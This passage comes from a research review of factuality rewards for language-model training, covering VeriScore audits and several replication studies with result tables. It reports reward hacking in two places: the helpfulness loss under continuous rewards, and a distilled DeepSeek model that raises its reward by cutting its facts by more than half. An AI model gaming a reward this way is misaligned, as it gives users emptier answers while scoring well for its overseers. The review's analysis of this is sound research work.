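Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels, and agreed on 78% of them about whether the web evidence supported the claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore had been right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for the untrained model's biographies, its true precision would be about 57% rather than the 35% VeriScore measured. That estimate is very rough, since the audit sampled claims evenly across VeriScore's labels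 and drew on two kinds of prompt. But VeriScore's false rejections could lower measured precision by more than any difference between methods in the shared benchmark.

The relevance labels have a similar bias. They were correct for 99% of the claims kept but only 55% of those removed, so the cuts of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

These checks weaken the negative results as well as the positive ones, and Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that a method could improve factuality in ways their scores don't measure.

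### Meta's reward as a baseline in other papers

Other groups have trained models with versions of the VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own methods. They are mainly interested in the new method, so they may tune the baseline less carefully, but they used more models than Meta did, including some that had already been trained to reason.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their own binary reward gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. In long answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 51.7% with the VeriScore reward and to 45.8% with the binary reward. The paper's results section instead gives the starting rate as 61.9%, which would reduce the VeriScore reward's effect from about 25 percentage points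 to 10. The 76.2% rate fits better with the 39.3% reduction that the paper claims for the binary reward.

The VeriScore reward also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, while the binary reward lowered it by 1.4%. Chen, Asai and colleagues treat this as a weakness of continuous rewards, which give partial credit and so leave more room for reward hacking. But they describe the baseline as VeriScore alone and test a judge of overall quality as a separate reward. Meta's recipe combines the two, and in Meta's ablation the win rate also fell below 50% without the judge. The loss of helpfulness is therefore consistent with Meta's results and does not count against the full recipe.

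*Only Say What You Know*, by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, re-implemented all three parts of the reward and tested it on five models. The table shows VeriScore before and after training, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.8 → 59.5 | 56.4 → 54.4 | 63.2 → 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 → 68.0 | 62.9 → 63.0 | 67.7 → 80.6 |
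| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 → 59.9 | 55.1 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 73.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 → 65.2 | 60.2 → 60.3 | 79.4 → 78.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 → 69.2 | 62.7 → 64.9 | 79.9 → 81.1 |

The F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta trained, rose by 6.4 points, nearly all from recall. Precision rose by 0.1 points, compared with 23 in Meta's paper. The re-implemented reward includes the detail term, which Meta left out for its main model, and this could explain why the model learned to give more detail instead of making fewer errors. The F1 scores of the Qwen3 models, which already reason before they answer, rose or fell by less than two points.

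The starting scores differ so much that only the direction of change is comparable. On the 421 hardest FACTORY prompts, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 58.9% in the Peking and Microsoft team's tests and 22.2% in Meta's. After training, it fell to 50.1% in the team's tests and rose to 54.8% in Meta's. The team used GPT-5 inside VeriScore, which may account for part of the gap.

Binary and continuous rewards did about equally well in this study, with average F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other on all five models. The study therefore did not reproduce the advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for the binary reward on long answers.

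Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, changed Meta's reward more heavily. They replaced its precision term with one that is 1 if every sentence in the answer is supported and 0 otherwise, and kept the detail term and the judge's vote with weights of 0.1. They measured the share of answers with no unsupported sentences and how well each answer covered a checklist of points that a good answer should include.

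| | Qwen3 4B, before | After | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported sentence | 21.4% | 30.8% | 20.6% | 49.6% |
| Checklist coverage | 0.459 | 0.418 | 0.364 | 0.223 |
| Factual sentences per answer | 16.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Creative writing, win rate | 20.8% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% |

The DeepSeek model, a small Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, made its answers safer by cutting the number of facts in them by more than half. The detail term had too little weight to prevent this. Going from 19 supported sentences to 9 lowers the reward by only 0.1 × (ln 20 − ln 10), or 0.07, while removing the last unsupported sentence raises it by 1. Training on the all-or-nothing term alone had nearly the same effect, with 8.6 factual sentences per answer.

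Meta's precision term penalizes a single error in a long answer only slightly, so this collapse is evidence about the modified reward, not Meta's. Wang and colleagues do support one criticism of both rewards. The detail term rewards more supported statements and the vote rewards being preferred overall, but neither specifies which facts the question calls for. After training, Qwen3 4B wrote about four more factual sentences per answer but covered slightly less of the checklist.
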